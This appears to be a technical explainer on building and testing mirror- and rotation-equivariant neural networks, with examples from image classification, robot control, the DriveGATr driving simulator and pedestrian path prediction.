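In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) build image networks from two kinds of internal numbers. One kind stays the same when the image is mirrored, and the other changes sign. For example, if a and b are the brightnesses of the left and right halves of a photo, mirroring the photo leaves a + b the same and changes the sign of a − b.

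Suppose one layer of the network calculates a weighted sum of these two numbers. The weight on a − b must be zero if the result should stay the same after mirroring, and the weight on a + b must be zero if the result should change sign, as a steering angle does. This removes half the possible weights and about half the arithmetic. The network can still use the information in a − b, because its non-linear steps can turn it into a number that mirroring leaves unchanged, such as the size of the difference. On ImageNet, a standard photo collection, the larger networks of this kind were about as accurate as ordinary ones, or better, with half the computation.

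Small programming choices can break the symmetry. Suppose a filter 3 pixels wide moves 2 pixels at a time across a row of 8 pixels, numbered 0 to 7. It starts at pixels 0, 2 and 4, so it never reads pixel 7. When the row is mirrored, the filter misses what used to be pixel 0 instead. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) notes that many common networks have this defect when the image width is even. *SSR* (2026) avoids it in a humanoid robot controller by requiring the difference between the row's width and the filter's width to be divisible by the step. A row of 9 pixels meets this condition, since 9 − 3 = 6.

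Part of the second control program designed by Zhuang and colleagues was probably not mirror-equivariant, although every step should have been. The program refines random numbers into a movement over many steps. After training on one side only, it succeeded with the nut in 92% of attempts on that side and in none on the other. They attribute this failure to the fresh random noise added at each step, but this noise is as likely as its mirror image, so it should not favour either side. Adding mirrored copies to the training data then raised success on the other side to 54%. The copies should have made no difference to an exactly equivariant network, because a mirrored copy has the same effect on its training as the original.

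### DriveGATr: rotation and translation without reflection

*Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DriveGATr, a model that simulates the movements of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Its design respects rotation and translation symmetry. It represents each position and heading as a set of eight numbers that change in a fixed way when the scene turns or moves, and every layer of the network preserves this behaviour. Near the end, the network converts its results into each road user's own frame, where "forward" means the same thing whichever way the street runs. It then picks an action for each road user, and a separate motion model turns the actions into paths.

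To test this, the team ran three models on recorded scenes and on the same scenes turned by 90° and moved by 100 metres. At every step, each model took its highest-scoring action instead of sampling one at random, so the two sets of paths could be compared directly. The comparison models are transformers, the type of network DriveGATr is also based on, and all models in the table have about 3 million parameters. Realism is scored from 0 to 1, and the error is the smallest average displacement error among 32 simulated futures of 8 seconds.

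| Model | Treatment of rotation and translation | Same paths after the change? | Realism | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Trained on turned and moved copies | No | 0.726 | 1.67 m |
| Transformer + DRoPE | Translation built in | No | 0.721 | 1.92 m |
| Transformer + RPE | Both built in, by comparing every pair of objects | Not tested | 0.725 | 1.75 m |
| DriveGATr | Both built in | Yes | 0.762 | 1.42 m |

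DriveGATr's success follows from its design. Xu and colleagues show the paths as pictures and give no violation rate, so it is unclear how large the transformers' failures are.

Equivariance alone doesn't explain DriveGATr's higher realism, because the transformer with RPE is also equivariant and did no better than the plain transformer. Comparing every pair of objects takes so much memory that the team limited each road user in the RPE model to eight others and four pieces of map, whereas DriveGATr can use the whole scene. When the researchers limited DriveGATr to four pieces of map, its realism fell from 0.762 to 0.748 on a small sample. The most realistic model in their comparison, a fine-tuned version of SMART with 7 million parameters, scored 0.771.

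#### Why a designer may leave out reflection

DriveGATr is based on an earlier network that also builds in reflection symmetry. Xu and colleagues dropped it because right-hand traffic rules make driving scenes asymmetric. They also added terms to the layers, which are compatible with rotation and translation but not with reflection.

For example, suppose a model predicts that every walker will move 1 metre to their right. It would then predict that a walker at (2, 0) who faces north will move to (3, 0).

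- **Rotation:** After a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the walker is at (0, 2) and faces west. Their right is now north, so the rule predicts (0, 3), which is where the same rotation sends (3, 0).
- **Reflection:** After mirroring about x = 0, the walker is at (−2, 0) and still faces north. The rule predicts (−1, 0), but the mirror image of (3, 0) is (−3, 0).

A mirror-equivariant model can't contain this rule. It can still keep right on a marked road by following the lane directions, because the tester mirrors those too, but an unmarked car park has no lane directions to follow. Leaving out reflection symmetry therefore preserves useful knowledge in a system that will operate only in right-hand traffic. A developer whose system must handle both right-hand and left-hand traffic might prefer to include it, since every recording of one would then also serve as an example of the other.

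### Averaging over mirrored copies

A program can make any model with numerical outputs mirror-equivariant without retraining it. Let f be the model and m the reflection. The program runs the model on the scene and on its mirror image, mirrors the second output back, and takes the average:

f̄(x) = ½[f(x) + m f(mx)].

To check that f̄ is equivariant, replace x with mx:

f̄(mx) = ½[f(mx) + m f(mmx)]
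= ½[f(mx) + m f(x)], because two reflections cancel out,
= m · ½[m f(mx) + f(x)], because the reflection of an average is the average of the reflections,
= m f̄(x).

Suppose the model places a walker 0.5 metres to the right of the centre line in the original scene and 0.1 metres to the right in the mirrored one. Mirroring the second prediction back puts the walker 0.1 metres to the left, so the average of the two predictions is 0.2 metres to the right. Applying the same procedure to the mirrored scene gives 0.2 metres to the left, as equivariance requires.

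For other transformations, the program averages over every version of the input. *Equivariance via Minimal Frame Averaging for More Symmetries and Efficiency* (2024) points out that this becomes impractical when there are many versions, or infinitely many, as with rotation by any angle. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) proves that averaging over a smaller set is enough if the set changes along with the input in the right way.

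Averaging trajectories is risky because the average of a left turn and a right turn may lead off the road. For a model that returns 20 paths per run, the program can instead mirror the second run's paths back and keep all 40. The combined set is equivariant, and no path is distorted.

Averaging can also increase error when the data are not symmetric, even if the correct answers are. Lawrence and colleagues prove that in linear regression with more examples than features, averaging after training can make the error arbitrarily large, whereas training on transformed copies always helps. For example, suppose the correct answer equals u, a number that mirroring leaves unchanged, and another number, v, changes sign under mirroring but almost always equals u in the recordings. A fitted model might predict 100u − 99v, which is close to u on the recordings, but averaging its predictions for each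 scene and its mirror image cancels v and leaves 100u.

### Moving the input to a standard pose

Canonicalization turns every input into a standard version before the model sees it and then reverses the change in the output. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) gives the usual formula,

φ(x) = c(x) · f(c(x)⁻¹ · x),

where c(x) is the transformation that leads from the standard version to x. For mirroring, the program might mirror a scene whenever the nearest person is on the walker's right, so that the model always receives scenes with that person on the left. If the program mirrored the scene, it mirrors the predicted path back.

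*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to images. Its method, FoCAL, generates several versions of a photo and scores how typical each one looks, using the image generator Stable Diffusion and CLIP, a model that matches images with words. It then passes the most typical version to the classifier. An upside-down photo produces the same set of eight rotated versions as the upright photo, so FoCAL chooses the same one.

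- **Viewpoint:** For objects seen from the most difficult angles, accuracy rose from 12% to 62%. A 3D generator supplied the alternative views.
- **Lighting:** CLIP's accuracy rose by an average of 9.9 points on photos with shifted colours and 4.1 points on photos with altered contrast.
- **Rotation:** A small classifier trained on rotated copies scored 72.0% on rotated photos. FoCAL without such training gave 72.1%, and the two together gave 73.2%.

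The method is slow because it has to create and score every candidate, and continuous changes such as colour typically require 50 to 100 of them. Singhal and colleagues warn that an invariant answer may still be wrong, because the classifier may misclassify the chosen version. Typicality works well for rotation because most photos are upright. The main experiments don't include mirroring, for which typicality would be a weaker guide because a photo and its mirror image often look equally typical.

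Canonicalization also has a problem with nearly symmetric inputs. If the nearest person is almost straight ahead, a shift of one centimetre can change whether the program mirrors the scene, and the prediction may jump. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) measured such jumps for clouds of 3D points. Near a symmetric cloud, the network's outputs for neighbouring inputs differed by 4.1% on average, compared with 0.09% near an ordinary one.

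### Why the predicted path stays on the centre line

A mirror-equivariant model that returns a single path for each person must predict that two people approaching each other on the centre line of the symmetric corridor will walk straight into each other, even if everyone in the recordings steps to the right.

Let the centre line be y = 0, so the reflection m sends (x, y) to (x, −y). Let s be the scene and f(s) the predicted path of one walker.

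1. Mirroring leaves the scene unchanged, so ms = s.
2. The model is equivariant, so f(ms) = m f(s).
3. Together, these give f(s) = m f(s). The predicted path is its own mirror image.
4. Each point (x, y) on the path must therefore equal (x, −y). This requires y = −y, so y = 0.

The proof doesn't depend on the training data or the size of the network. The general principle is that the output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetries of its input. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023) describe this principle, which goes back to the physicist Pierre Curie in 1894, in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*.

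Exactly symmetric scenes are rare when positions can take any value, but nearly symmetric scenes also cause trouble. Suppose one walker is 1 centimetre off the centre line and everything else is symmetric. Mirroring moves this walker by 2 centimetres. If the model's output can change by at most k times the change in its input, the predicted path and its mirror image can be at most 2k centimetres apart, so the path stays within k centimetres of the centre line. To predict a 30-centimetre step to the side, k must be at least 30, which would make the model very sensitive to small errors in the walker's recorded position.

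#### Predicting a distribution

A model that returns a probability distribution can avoid predicting the centre line. But the mirror relation still requires it to give the two sides equal probability, as in the 70/30 corridor example.

Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, recommend equivariant distributions for this kind of problem and give a method for adding them to existing networks. The simplest version adds random numbers, or noise, to the input. If one set of random numbers produces a step to the right, its mirror image produces a step to the left, and both sets are equally likely. Each predicted path can then leave the centre line even though the distribution is symmetric. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh note that a network whose output changes smoothly may need a lot of noise to break the symmetry, which could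 make it less accurate on new data.

They propose a looser rule, relaxed equivariance, which lets a model give any of the mirrored answers when the input is symmetric. The model's output could then always be a step to the right in the perfectly symmetric corridor. But if the walker stands 1 centimetre to one side of the centre, the scene is no longer its own mirror image and the ordinary rule applies again. If the model has this walker step right, it must have a walker 1 centimetre to the other side step left, so it still can't represent a general preference for the right.

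A better way to handle a local custom is to give the model its location and change the country when mirroring the scene. The scene and its mirror image are then different inputs, so the proof no longer applies.

### Testing a model that is designed to pass

If a network is exactly mirror-equivariant, it passes the mirror test even before training, when its weights are random, so passing is not evidence that it has learned how people move. The test can still expose bugs in the code, such as a filter that skips the last column of pixels, a heading that the program fails to mirror, or a preparation step that treats left and right differently. Only rounding errors should remain, so the tester can set a very small tolerance. Made-up scenes work as well as recorded ones. If the model draws random numbers, the tester has to mirror those too or compare distributions.

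Averaging can hide a fault. Suppose a model predicts a step of 0.5 metres to the right in both the original and the mirrored scene. Mirroring the second prediction back turns it into a step of 0.5 metres to the left, so the average is a straight path. The averaged model passes the mirror test even though the two predictions are a metre apart. The tester should also run the test on the original model, without averaging.

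A model trained on transformed copies can still fail, so testing it with the same transformation usefully checks whether the training worked. But passing is weaker evidence of how the model will handle other changes. The classifier trained on turns of up to 10° would probably do well in a test with turns of 5°, yet it was wrong about more than half of the photos in the wider test. YNet's higher violation rate for rescaling fits this pattern. If a developer adds mirrored copies to the training data after a failed mirror test, the tester needs a different relation to check whether the model has improved more generally.

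Rotating a scene tests only DriveGATr's code, but mirroring it also tests what the model has learned about traffic, because the model's design does not determine how its output changes when the scene is mirrored.
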